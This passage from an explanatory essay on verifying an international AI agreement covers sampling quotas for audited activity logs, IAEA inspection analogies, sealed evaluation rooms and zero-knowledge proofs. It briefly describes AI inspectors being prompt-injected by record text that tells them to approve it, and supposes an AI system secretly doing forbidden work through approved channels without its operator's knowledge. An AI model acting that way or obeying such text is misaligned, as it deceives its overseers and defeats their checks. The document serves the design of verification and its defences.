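If the operator supplies a manifest that labels each entry, the verifier can challenge a larger share of the training jobs than of the chatbot conversations, instead of sampling evenly from the whole log.

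Suppose a log has 990,000 entries labelled "inference" and 10,000 labelled "training", and the operator has run 100 forbidden training jobs. The verifier can spread 300 challenges evenly over the log, or draw 200 from the training entries and 100 from the rest. With the second method, its chance of finding at least one forbidden job depends on how the operator labelled them.

| How the verifier spreads 300 challenges | Forbidden jobs labelled "training" | Forbidden jobs labelled "inference" |
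|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the log | 3% | 3% |
| 200 on training, 100 on inference | 87% | 1% |

Targeting entries by label works very well against an operator that labels its jobs correctly and hopes the verifier won't look inside. It makes matters worse if the operator lies, because the operator will use whichever label the verifier samples least. The verifier therefore has to keep sampling entries that look harmless, and lying about labels has to be risky for the operator.

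The sealed evaluation environment can compare each opened entry's label with its contents. The agreement should make a false label a violation even on a permitted job. Otherwise, the operator could mislabel thousands of harmless jobs as cover for the forbidden ones. An operator that mislabels a job would also have to falsify its header, because an "inference" job whose header shows 64 chips working together on a single task for three and a half hours would stand out. The verifier could then compare the false header with evidence from outside the log.

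The operator must commit to the manifest at the same time as the records, or it could change labels after learning which ones interest the verifier. Colorado's rule is again a model, requiring counties to keep their ballot manifests independently of the voting system, check that the number of vote records equals the number of ballot cards listed, and hash the manifest before the dice are rolled.

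Even if the verifier never opens an entry, the labels show how an operator divides its computing between training and serving customers. A sudden rise in entries labelled "evaluation" might reveal a product release weeks in advance. Detailed labels would also help a spy find the records worth stealing. The parties could use only a few broad labels, or keep the manifest inside the sealed environment. With a sealed manifest, the verifier would ask for 200 random entries labelled "training", and the environment would draw them without showing the verifier the list.

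### Blind challenges over intervals

In Cankaya's draft, the manifest is optional. The network taps compute hashes of traffic slices without knowing where one file ends and the next begins, so a hash reveals neither the content nor its type. Without the manifest's labels, the verifier can only challenge an interval of consecutive hashes long enough to cover complete files. With them, the operator states, for example, that the hashes between two times cover the file that holds a model's answer to a particular request. The labels only help the verifier choose what to challenge. Cankaya does not ask it to trust them, since the evaluation environment can check them.

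Blind intervals are wasteful. If each file covers 1,000 hashes, an interval must contain 1,999 to guarantee that it includes a whole file, and nearly half of what the operator opens may then be fragments of other files. The waste is greater in real traffic, because files vary in length and one link carries many customers' data along with remote logins and file transfers. The operator has to bring everything in the interval into the sealed environment, even material unrelated to the challenge.

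Blind challenges use no labels that the operator could falsify, and they don't give the verifier an overview of the operator's work. The verifier can still target challenges by time, because both sides record when each hash arrives. For example, a verifier with a tip about 02:10 on 14 March can challenge the hashes from that minute.

A hash tree over activity records avoids the waste, since each leaf covers one whole record and the verifier can challenge it without a label. But the operator's software sets where each record begins and ends, so it could split a forbidden experiment into a dozen innocent-looking jobs. With a tap, the operator doesn't control those boundaries. For the tree, it seems best to draw most entries without regard to labels and to use a coarse manifest to pick the rest.

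### Dividing the challenges

Colorado's election audits combine judgement with chance. The secretary of state chooses which contests to audit and must consider, among other things, how close they were and whether there is any "cause for concern" about their accuracy. Dice rolls then determine which ballots the auditors examine. In 2025 the state named the contests on 7 November, a week before the counties finished counting. A treaty should not copy that timing, because an operator that knew what the verifier planned to check before committing to its logs could hide forbidden work elsewhere.

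An AI agreement could use most of the challenges on randomly chosen entries and reserve a few for entries the verifier suspects. If 1 per cent of an operator's records are forbidden, 300 random challenges have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reserving 30 of the 300 lowers the chance that the random challenges alone will find one to only 93 per cent, while reserving half lowers it to 78 per cent.

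The operator will want the reserve to be small, because the verifier might aim any reserved challenge at the operator's secrets, while a random challenge is provably not aimed at them. The operator may also demand a stated reason for each reserved challenge, and the verifier will object that a reason can expose an informant. The verifier will also want to save unused challenges, because leads arrive irregularly and a tip in June may concern a job from March. The operator will reply that the verifier could then demand dozens of the operator's most sensitive records at once during a crisis. A cap on how many challenges the verifier can carry over would partly address both concerns.

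An operator that knows the seed can recompute the random picks and so identify the verifier's own, even if the verifier gives no reason for them. A modified coin flip would prevent this. The verifier commits to its number and receives the operator's as before, but reveals its own only inside the sealed evaluation environment. The verifier then sends the operator one shuffled list of 300 entries. The environment confirms that at least 270 of them follow from the seed, and reports nothing else. Dice and public beacons cannot hide the verifier's picks this way, because everyone sees the seed they produce.

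The two sides will also argue about exemptions. An operator that runs military systems may want to exclude those systems' entries from reserved challenges altogether, and the verifier will answer that any exempt category is the obvious place to hide forbidden research. They could compromise by exempting these entries from targeted challenges but leaving them in the random draw.

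## How many entries may be opened

The challenge quota determines how small a violation the verifier can expect to find. If a share p of the entries are bad, meaning that opening one would reveal a violation, a single random draw misses them with probability 1 − p. All of k independent draws miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one bad entry is:

```
P(find) = 1 - (1 - p)^k
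```

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1 per cent of entries. The figure is correct, since the chance that every challenge misses is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.041.

A verifier that opens n entries and finds nothing bad can be 95 per cent confident that the bad share of the log, p, is less than roughly 3/n. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives this limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean openings and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. After 10,000 it is 0.03 per cent, as Cankaya also finds.

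Neither calculation depends on the size of the log. Cankaya concludes that the amount of checking need not grow with the amount of computing being monitored. That is true if the verifier cares about the share of the log that is bad, but a treaty violation usually depends on how much forbidden work took place.

### Ten bad records in a million

Suppose that ten of the million records in a day's log describe a forbidden project. If the verifier checks a sample of 3,000 records and finds none that do, it can conclude only that the log probably contains fewer than 1,000 such records. That doesn't rule out a violation if ten are enough to break the agreement.

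With counts this small, it helps to use the formula for draws without repeats. If the log has N entries, of which D are bad, and the operator opens n different ones, then:

```
P(miss) = (N-D)/N × (N-D-1)/(N-1) × ... × (N-D-n+1)/(N-n+1)
        ≈ (1 - n/N)^D
```

The second line comes from considering each bad record instead of each opening. The sample includes any given bad record with probability n/N, and a miss occurs only if it includes none of the D bad records. For ten bad records and 3,000 openings, the chance of a miss is 0.997^10, or 97 per cent.

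| Bad records in a million | Chance that 3,000 openings find one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |

Avoiding repeats helps only when the sample is a large part of the log. Finding one of the ten records with 95 per cent probability would take 259,000 draws without repeats, or almost 300,000 if repeats were allowed. Neither quota is realistic, because no operator would open a quarter of its log to a rival.

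### The formula nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same problem when it checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It begins by deciding how much missing material would matter. This amount, the "significant quantity", is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For low-enriched uranium, the fuel of most power reactors, it is 75 kilograms of the isotope U-235. The IAEA then works out how many items the state would have to falsify to obtain that much, and how many items the inspectors must measure:

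```
D = significant quantity / average mass per item   (rounded up)
n = N × (1 - β^(1/D))
```

β is the chance of a miss that the agency is willing to accept. The second line is the approximation above, solved for n. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of U-235. A state would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to divert 75 kilograms. For a 50 per cent chance of detection, the formula gives 4.5, so inspectors measure five assemblies. By the exact formula, the chance of finding a dummy is 56 per cent with five measurements and 48 per cent with four. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the IAEA's formula overestimates the required sample size by at most three items in any case relevant to inspectors.

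The IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detection only for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are closest to a weapon. It accepts 50 per cent for low-enriched uranium and 20 per cent when inspectors are only checking the seals on such material. An AI agreement could also vary its targets, with a higher target for training jobs than for chatbot conversations.

Inspectors also vary how carefully they measure, because a state could empty 15 containers or skim a little from every one. In Geist's example of a store with 200 items of about 5 kilograms each, the agency's software prescribes six quick measurements to find empty items, three more precise ones to find partly emptied items, and a single laboratory analysis to find skimming. One analysis is enough because a state that skimmed 75 kilograms evenly would leave every item about 7.5 per cent short. Similarly, an operator could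 run a few wholly forbidden jobs or hide a small forbidden experiment in each of many permitted jobs. The verifier could respond by having the checker read many job headers and fewer full transcripts, and rerun only a handful of computations.

Nobody has yet defined a significant quantity for AI research. Cankaya asks what scale of covert evasion would matter, and whether defeating a slowdown would take several hidden training runs, but offers no figure. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fairly well, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI experiment falls as algorithms improve. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering their figure and raising the quota.

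### Drawing by computing time

The IAEA's formula assumes that all items in a group have the same mass. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when their masses vary and the operator takes the material from as few items as possible. Fuel assemblies vary only modestly in mass, but entries in an activity log vary enormously in size. If entries are drawn at random with equal odds, nearly all of those opened will be trivial.

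The parties can reduce the number of openings by sampling computing time instead of records. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and that the ten forbidden jobs each occupy 200 chips all day. Together these jobs use 48,000 chip-hours, or 2 per cent of the total. The parties number the day's chip-hours from 1 to 2.4 million and pick numbers at random, and the operator opens the job that used each chosen chip-hour. Each draw has a 2 per cent chance of landing on a forbidden job, so 150 draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^150), compared with the 259,000 openings needed when every record is equally likely to be drawn.

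The hash tree can support this if each inner node carries the sum of the chip-hours below it, a version of the summaries that Crosby and Wallach proposed. The operator can then prove which record covers a given chip-hour, such as number 1,204,377. The proof also reveals neighbouring totals, so it should stay inside the sealed evaluation environment.

With a significant quantity of S chip-hours and a total of T chip-hours in the period, the number of draws needed for 95 per cent confidence is simply:

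```
draws ≈ 3 × T / S
```

For S = 48,000 and a single day's log, this gives 150 openings. For a whole month's log it gives 4,500, because the same project's share of the log is thirty times smaller. Cankaya's conclusion about size fails if the dangerous amount of computing is fixed, because a data centre twice as large then needs twice as many openings.

Random draws still can't reliably detect small experiments, like those on fewer than eight chips that Scher describes. Eight chips are 0.008 per cent of this data centre. If they ran a forbidden experiment all month, 150 draws from the month's log would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 37,000 draws.

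An operator can also try to make a large project look small by splitting it into thousands of little jobs. The chance that a draw selects one of them stays the same, because their combined computing time is unchanged. But each opened job reveals less, since a job of a few chip-hours could be a test of almost anything. To counter this, the agreement could let one draw open every job in the same project, though this would expose more of the operator's work each time.

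Understating the chip-hours is more effective. If the operator logs each forbidden job as 48 chip-hours instead of 4,800, the chance that 150 draws find one falls from 95 per cent to 3 per cent. But the log must add up to the data centre's capacity, so the operator has to account for the missing 47,520 chip-hours by inflating other jobs or reporting running chips as idle. The verifier can check for either only with evidence from outside the log.

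### When the check itself misses

All these figures assume that the checker recognises every violation it opens. If it recognises only a share s of them, the formula becomes:

```
P(find) = 1 - (1 - p × s)^k
```

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) shows how low s can be. The experiment used a small chain of AI steps whose answers vary from run to run. To check a logged answer, a verifier reruns the step several times, measures how much each new answer differs in meaning from the logged one, and accepts the record if the median distance is below a threshold. With a threshold tuned in advance, the check accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when the record contained a made-up answer to the same question, the check accepted it in 27 of 29 trials. Running the step more times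 did not help, because extra runs only give a more precise measurement of the same distance.

If 1 per cent of the log were bad, 300 openings would find a violation 95 per cent of the time with a check that never misses, but only 19 per cent of the time with one that catches two fabrications in 29. The verifier would then need about 4,300 openings to get back to 95 per cent. Alimoğlu also tried setting a separate threshold for each execution, which caught 19 of the 29. With that check, 300 openings would find a violation 86 per cent of the time. Improving a poor check can therefore help the verifier more than any increase in the quota it could negotiate. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that misses are random. An operator that has found a disguise that always works can use it on every forbidden job, and no number of openings will expose those jobs.

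Checks also raise false alarms. If one honest record in 45 fails, as in Alimoğlu's test, 300 openings of an honest log produce about seven alarms. If 1 per cent of the jobs were forbidden, they would add about three more, even if the checker caught every one. An honest log could also produce ten alarms by chance, so a single month's count could not show whether the operator had run forbidden jobs.

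### What deters a state that wants to stay hidden

The verifier may not need a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation. Cryptographers traditionally design for either a semi-honest adversary, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious one, which will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a third type, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had companies, politicians and diplomats in mind. Their definition requires that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, the "deterrence factor". An adversary that accepts this risk may still cheat successfully.

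One of their protocols uses challenge-based opening. One party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other chooses all but one of them to open and check. With the other settings chosen to match, ε is one half with three copies and about nine tenths with ten. The parties can open nearly everything because the opened copies contain no secrets. An operator's records do contain secrets, so a treaty has to rely on a far smaller sample.

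Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements with a simple rule:

```
chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain
```

Suppose that a forbidden project would be worth $1 billion to the operator's government, and that sanctions and retaliation would cost it $10 billion. Any chance of detection above 10 per cent should then deter it. If the project accounts for 0.1 per cent of the entries, about 106 random openings are enough, compared with 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A heavier penalty can therefore reduce the number of openings needed, which suits an honest operator. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model so that whoever detects cheating also receives a certificate that convinces third parties, and argues that the fear of public exposure makes even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. In an AI agreement, a signed verdict from the sealed environment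 could serve as the certificate.

The rule fails if one missed run could be decisive. A government that expects a forbidden training run to give it a lasting military advantage may value that run more than it fears any penalty, particularly if the advantage would let it ignore the penalty. Deterring it would then require a chance of detection above 100 per cent, which no quota can provide.

Timing makes this worse, because by the time the verifier opens a record from March, the operator has had the results for weeks. Aumann and Lindell distinguish between a weaker version of their model, in which a cheater keeps what it learned even when caught, and a stronger version, in which it gets nothing. AI logs fit the weaker version. Cankaya accepts that the consequences must come in time for deterrence to work.

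One partial answer is that forbidden research may take many runs, and the operator has to hide all of them. If each month's challenges have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a project, a year-long project has a 72 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 10 per cent for one that takes a single month. Another is to use several layers of detection, as Cankaya does, so that a cheater has to evade all of them at every attempt. But Cankaya concedes that a state could secretly test evasion methods on a copy of the verification system and use only those that worked, so the real chance of detection may be lower than the designers calculate.

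Readers of Cankaya's proposal challenged a different assumption, that an alarm means cheating. One pointed out that AI inspectors judging whether work is permitted will raise many false alarms, and that a cheating operator could use these to persuade the verifier to disregard the real ones. Another argued that a cheater can succeed without evading the sample, by keeping its violations rare enough to blend in with the false alarms and waiting for the verifier to get used to dismissing alarms. This reader added that the false alarm rate is a property of the detector, so diplomats cannot negotiate it away.

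Cankaya's draft calls for testing to find the typical false alarms and for an agreed procedure that ends by attributing each one to error or malice, but it does not specify the procedure. In the discussion, Cankaya gave a fuller answer to the related objection that AI computations never repeat exactly. Cankaya replied that running a finished model usually does give identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader conceded the point. Some checks, such as whether an approved model produced a logged answer, can therefore produce almost no false alarms. For training, the reader still saw no way to recheck a sample with little computation, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya suggested starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards. Judging what a job was for, which is the most important judgement for an agreement restricting AI research,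 will remain the weak point.

Another reader noted that the covert model describes governments and may not fit an AI system that breaks the rules on its own initiative. Such a system could do forbidden work through approved channels without its operator's knowledge, and a penalty on a state may not deter it. Random openings could still find the work, since the formulas do not depend on motive.

### Setting the quota

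Each additional opening adds less to the verifier's chance of detecting bad records than the one before. If 1 per cent of the log is bad, the first 100 openings give a 63 per cent chance of detection, the next 100 add 23 percentage points, and the next 100 add 9. The operator's exposure, however, rises almost in proportion to the number of openings. Suppose 50 records in a million describe the operator's most valuable secrets. A random sample of 300 has a 1.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 3,000 has a 14 per cent chance. A sample of 259,000 would bring about 13 of the 50 into the sealed environment.

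If entries are drawn in proportion to computing time, the operator can no longer rely on chance to keep its largest project out of the sealed environment. A flagship training run that uses 30 per cent of the chips would receive about 45 of 150 draws, so it is practically certain to be selected. The operator has to open it only once, so it opens fewer records than there are draws.

Zero-knowledge proofs would make the bargain easier, because they expose no records and computing power would then set the limit. Cankaya works through an example based on zkLLM, an existing prototype that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a mid-sized language model processed a given text correctly. A data centre that used 100 of its 200,000 chips for this could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If none failed in a day, a verifier could be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.028 per cent of requests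 broke the rules. The data centre in the example handles 17 billion requests a day, so almost five million could still be in violation. The proofs also show only which model did the work, not whether its purpose was allowed.

The parties have to agree on how entries are chosen as well as how many may be opened. As a hypothetical example, the 100,000-chip data centre might accept 5,500 openings a month. Of these, 4,500 would be random draws weighted by computing time, and 500 would be random draws with equal odds, to catch jobs whose chip-hours the operator has understated. The verifier could choose the other 500 from entries it suspects. If the data centre logs 30 million records a month, it would open fewer than two in every 10,000.

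The period between draws should be shorter than the time a violation would need to achieve its aim. The IAEA similarly bases its detection times on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. A yearly draw would be too infrequent to catch a three-month project in time. If monthly draws continue, spreading the same work over a year does not help the operator escape detection, because the larger number of draws offsets the smaller share of work in each month, but it does delay discovery. The agreement should state the quota as a formula, such as 3 × T / S, so that it rises automatically when the operator installs more chips.

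Carrying over unused challenges makes sense only for those based on suspicion. Unused random draws should lapse, because saving them up would leave the operator without random checks in the meantime.

Random and targeted openings need separate pools for statistical as well as political reasons. The 3/n rule holds only for random draws. If the verifier opens 500 suspicious entries and all are clean, it has resolved those suspicions but learned little about the rest of the log. If ten of them are bad, it can't conclude that 2 per cent of the log is bad. The parties should therefore report the results from the two pools separately.

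**Opening more entries after a failure** has a precedent in ordinary quality control. The international standards body ISO (2022) describes a two-stage audit. The audited party passes if the first sample contains no faults and fails if it contains many. If the result is in between, the auditors take a second sample and base their decision on the total number of faults in both.

A treaty could use a second sample to allow for clerical errors, such as a wrong label on a harmless job. If an honest operator makes such errors in 0.1 per cent of its records, a sample of 300 will contain at least one about a quarter of the time. A rule that treated any error as a violation would therefore almost certainly lead to an accusation against the operator within a year. Instead, one error could trigger 1,000 further random openings, and the operator would fail if five or more of those records contained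 errors. The honest operator would pass this second stage 99.6 per cent of the time, while an operator with false labels on 1 per cent of its records would fail it 97 per cent of the time. No second sample is needed if an opened record plainly describes forbidden research.

ISO's plans also allow smaller samples for a party the auditors have reason to trust. Rival states should not copy this, because an operator could behave well for two years to earn a lower quota and then cheat. The verifier is also tempted to exploit the rules, since every alarm it raises would bring it more openings. The extra openings should therefore be chosen only at random and end after a fixed number of clean months.

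### Inspection quotas in arms treaties

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

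Ten missiles a year is a very small random sample. In a force of 400 missiles, roughly the number the United States keeps in silos, inspecting ten gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation only if a little over 100 of the missiles have too many warheads. The quota was acceptable because satellites could count silos and submarines, and each side regularly sent the other detailed data on its forces. An AI verifier has no satellite view of what a chip is computing, so it has to rely more on its sample.

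Other treaties allowed far more inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that for thirteen years American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This was possible because missiles are large and few. The data-centre equivalent would be opening every job above a certain size. In the example above, at most 2,400 jobs a day could exceed 1,000 chip-hours, but they would include most of the operator's valuable work.

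The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. An automated checker could open 3,000 records in a month at a single data centre. Inspectors' time sets the limit in nuclear inspections, but here the limit would be how many records the operator is willing to expose.

Suspicion-based challenges have a discouraging precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. No member has done so since the convention took effect in 1997. A request is in effect a public accusation, and it may embarrass the accuser if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically left such rights unused when a great power was the suspected violator's patron. In an AI agreement, the likely suspects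 would be great powers themselves.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend automatic triggers, so that unusual computing activity leads to an inspection without any state having to accuse another. A compulsory monthly draw has the same advantage. The verifier's own picks would also be less accusatory if it made some every month and sent them to the operator mixed in with the random ones.

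## What happens when an entry is challenged

A challenge is a short signed message that names a log, a list of entries and a deadline. Suppose that on 2 April the verifier sends its list for March, which includes entry 612,407 of 14 March, the record of the bank's 64-chip job. The operator signs a dated receipt. Alimoğlu's protocol for challenging logged AI steps has no such receipt, and Alimoğlu concedes that when a record fails to arrive, nobody can tell whether its owner refused, the network failed or the challenger made a mistake.

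A deadline of a few days for answering a challenge seems about right. Extra time doesn't help the operator change the record, because the root already fixes it, and a deadline of minutes would cause an incident whenever retrieval from an archive was slow. Over several weeks, however, the operator could tamper with other evidence or coach its staff for interviews.

The operator retrieves the record, its salt and the 20 hashes of its inclusion proof, and checks them against the root before handing anything over. The checker then recomputes the root and compares it with the one the verifier originally received. If they match, it checks that the record has every required field and the correct label in the manifest. It then decides whether the agreement permits the job, and gives a verdict. These steps are the same wherever the checker is, but its location determines who sees the bank's data.

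### Opening before human inspectors

The verifier could send inspectors to read the record at the data centre. Each side can recompute the root on its own laptop, so the verifier has to trust only the hash function and its own people. But the verifier learns everything in the record, and the operator has to trust the inspectors not to disclose it. Taking away their notes would not help much, since an expert can remember the idea behind a new training method. Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

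The main drawback of manual inspection is the labour it takes. If a transcript takes two hours to read, the 5,500 monthly openings in the earlier example would keep about 70 inspectors busy at a single data centre. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, for both secrecy and scale. Inspectors would still be useful for job headers, which are quick to read and reveal less, and for disputes that computers can't settle.

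### Inside a sealed evaluation environment

Cankaya's reference design puts the checker in an isolated room at the operator's site. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the design, emphasises at Cankaya's request that the design is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

Neither state can fully trust a chip that the other has made. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by altering only the chemical doping of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The room therefore holds at least three small computer clusters, with different hardware, software and suppliers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. The clusters might fill only three server racks in total. Both sides also rely on some optical parts simple enough for each to inspect.

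A challenge passes through the room as follows:

1. The verifier sends the challenge in over a one-way fibre link. The sending device has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving device has a sensor but no laser. The operator monitors the fibre on both sides of the one-way component to make sure that nothing travels back.
2. The operator sends in the requested material. Splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give all three clusters identical copies.
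3. Each cluster checks the hashes, reruns the computation and judges whether the agreement permits the work.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves only if they all agree.
5. A forwarding device that belongs to the operator converts the outgoing light to an electrical signal and back, and sends it in batches or at random times. This removes messages hidden in the light or its timing. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the operator has not altered the verdict.

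In Cankaya's version, each cluster first has to reassemble files from slices of network traffic. Using whole records from a hash tree would make this step unnecessary.

Reruns need fast AI chips, which are too complex to secure. A small, simple computer in each cluster therefore gives the chips the inputs but not the result that the operator logged. A compromised chip can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the logged result to copy.

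Judging a job's purpose requires an AI inspector. Cankaya points to *Agentic Witnessing*, an existing protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Such inspectors are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the record instructs the AI to approve it.

The verdict has to be minimal, because free text could be used to smuggle out data and three different clusters would never write the same report. The default disclosure is just the challenged hash if the record is in order, but it can point to the hashes of suspicious data if it is not. Nuclear inspectors have tried the same approach with CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements of warheads and shows inspectors only a pass or fail.

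The verifier's cluster can still leak information in one way, by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. For example, it could do this if a record concerns a military system. The clusters would then disagree and nothing would leave the room, but the lack of output would tell the verifier the answer to one yes-or-no question. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before becoming suspicious, and warns that even a few leaked bits could be consequential.

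A cluster that can choose when to fail can leak more than one bit per fault. If the verifier sees 300 separate outcomes a day, the position of one failure in the list conveys about 8 bits. One combined verdict for the day's batch would reduce this to one bit, but a single fault would then delay all 300 results.

Cankaya gives no price for the room, but the target for the whole verification system is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya also leaves open how to power the room securely and how each side should install its equipment.

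*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a different setting, a mutually verified data centre that runs privacy-preserving computations, and says this could be possible within a few years with serious effort. A shared centre would mean fewer rooms to guard, but records would have to leave the operator's site, even if only in encrypted form. Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs software in an encrypted environment and proves which software it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that this requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer, which rival states are unlikely to have.

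### Proving compliance without opening the record

For entry 612,407, the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows a record and salt that hash to the published root at that position, and that the record names an approved model and no more than 64 chips. The verifier would learn nothing else, and none of its devices would handle the bank's data. It would have to trust the mathematics, the proof software and the wording of the statement being proved.

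Simple statements can already be proved quickly. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) reports a test in which proving that a hidden number was below a limit took 6.2 milliseconds and checking the 608-byte proof took 1 millisecond. An operator could prove that a chip count was below a limit in the same way if it had committed to that field with the type of commitment the proof requires, rather than a salted hash. Gopalakrishna emphasises that the proof applies to the committed number, which may not be the true one.

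Proving that a record belongs to a tree is also fast with a suitable hash function. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) reports less than 160 milliseconds on a laptop for a tree with four billion leaves, but its tests used Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), a 30-level path takes about 1,500 constraints (equations that the proof must satisfy) with Poseidon, while SHA-256 needs about 7,500 for each 64-byte block. Each node in the activity log's tree takes two blocks, so a 30-level path would need about 450,000 constraints with SHA-256, 300 times as many as with Poseidon.

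That is still practical for a few hundred challenges. *zk-X509* (2026) used a general-purpose prover to check an ordinary digital certificate in about five minutes on a laptop. An operator that expects to need many proofs could also build a second tree with Poseidon from the start.

Proving what a model computed takes far more computing time, though that time is falling quickly. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system far faster than zkLLM, the prototype behind Cankaya's estimates. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, although each token uses only 16 billion of them. On one H100, it proves about 111 tokens a second in windows of 1,024 tokens. At that rate, 300 challenges of one window each would take 46 minutes. Anthropic proved the protocol correct with the proof checker Lean, but only tested the programs that implement it.

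Solberg's system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. At 300 proofs a day, that would take about 67 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter model.

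Training is even harder to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time needed to prove one fine-tuning step at two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For large training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of the numbers in a challenged step. If 1 per cent of the step's numbers were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would almost certainly include at least one of them. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

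Honest operators may also be unable to produce a proof. These systems mostly replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, and Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer version picks a different next token from the original in 7 to 9 per cent of positions. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that when this happens, an honest provider has no valid proof for what it ran. These failures depend on the hidden data, so they also leak information about it, as a deliberate fault does in the sealed room.

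The purpose of a job is the hardest thing to turn into a provable statement. The operator could prove that an agreed inspector model read the transcript and approved it. But Solberg tested sequences of at most 16,384 tokens, while a transcript of 1,000 actions could have hundreds of thousands. For now, zero-knowledge proofs seem best for numbers and model identities, and the sealed room for questions of purpose. Cankaya likewise treats the room as the first choice and the proofs as the backup until they mature.

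### What a failure proves

Cankaya's draft distinguishes three outcomes that stop a check early. It counts a missing record and a hash mismatch as the same outcome, although they have different causes.

| Failure | What it proves | Innocent cause | Guilty cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record arrives | The operator has not met its duty to produce the record | A failed disk or lost salt | The record describes forbidden work |
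| The hashes do not match | This is not what the operator committed to | A damaged file | The operator swapped in a harmless record |
| A rerun gives a different result | The record and the rerun do not describe the same computation | A wrong setting, faulty chip or software bug | A different model or program ran |
| The clusters disagree | At least one cluster is wrong | A hardware or software fault | One side is sabotaging the check |

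Missing and mismatched records, like missing salts, should have the same consequences as a proven violation.

An honest operator can often repair a damaged file. If one bit of a 10-kilobyte record has flipped, the operator can try flipping each of the 80,000 bits in turn until the hash matches, which takes a few seconds at most. The agreement can allow any number of attempts before the deadline, because only the original will match. A mismatch that reaches the checker is hard to excuse, because the operator could have checked the hash before submitting the file.

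A failed rerun is more ambiguous. In one of Alimoğlu's early tests, two honest answers to the same question came out 0.95 apart, well above the 0.608 limit Alimoğlu later set, because the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. Chips also make occasional silent errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing these errors from cheating as an open problem. The pattern of mismatches may help. A faulty chip should cause mismatches in all kinds of jobs, so mismatches confined to one project would point to the operator.

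Disagreement between the clusters doesn't prove anything about the record. Because all three must agree, the operator can also block a guilty verdict by having its own cluster report a different result. The fault budget can therefore hide violations as well as leaks. After a disagreement, the parties should keep the record sealed in the room and repeat the check on replacement hardware, so that a false fault only delays the verdict.

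### Lost records and tolerance

Suppose an honest operator loses 0.1 per cent of its records and the verifier challenges 300 records a day. On average, 0.3 challenges will fail each day, or nine over 30 days. The chance of no failures in that time is about one in 8,000. If every failure counted as a violation, the operator would almost certainly violate the agreement within a month.

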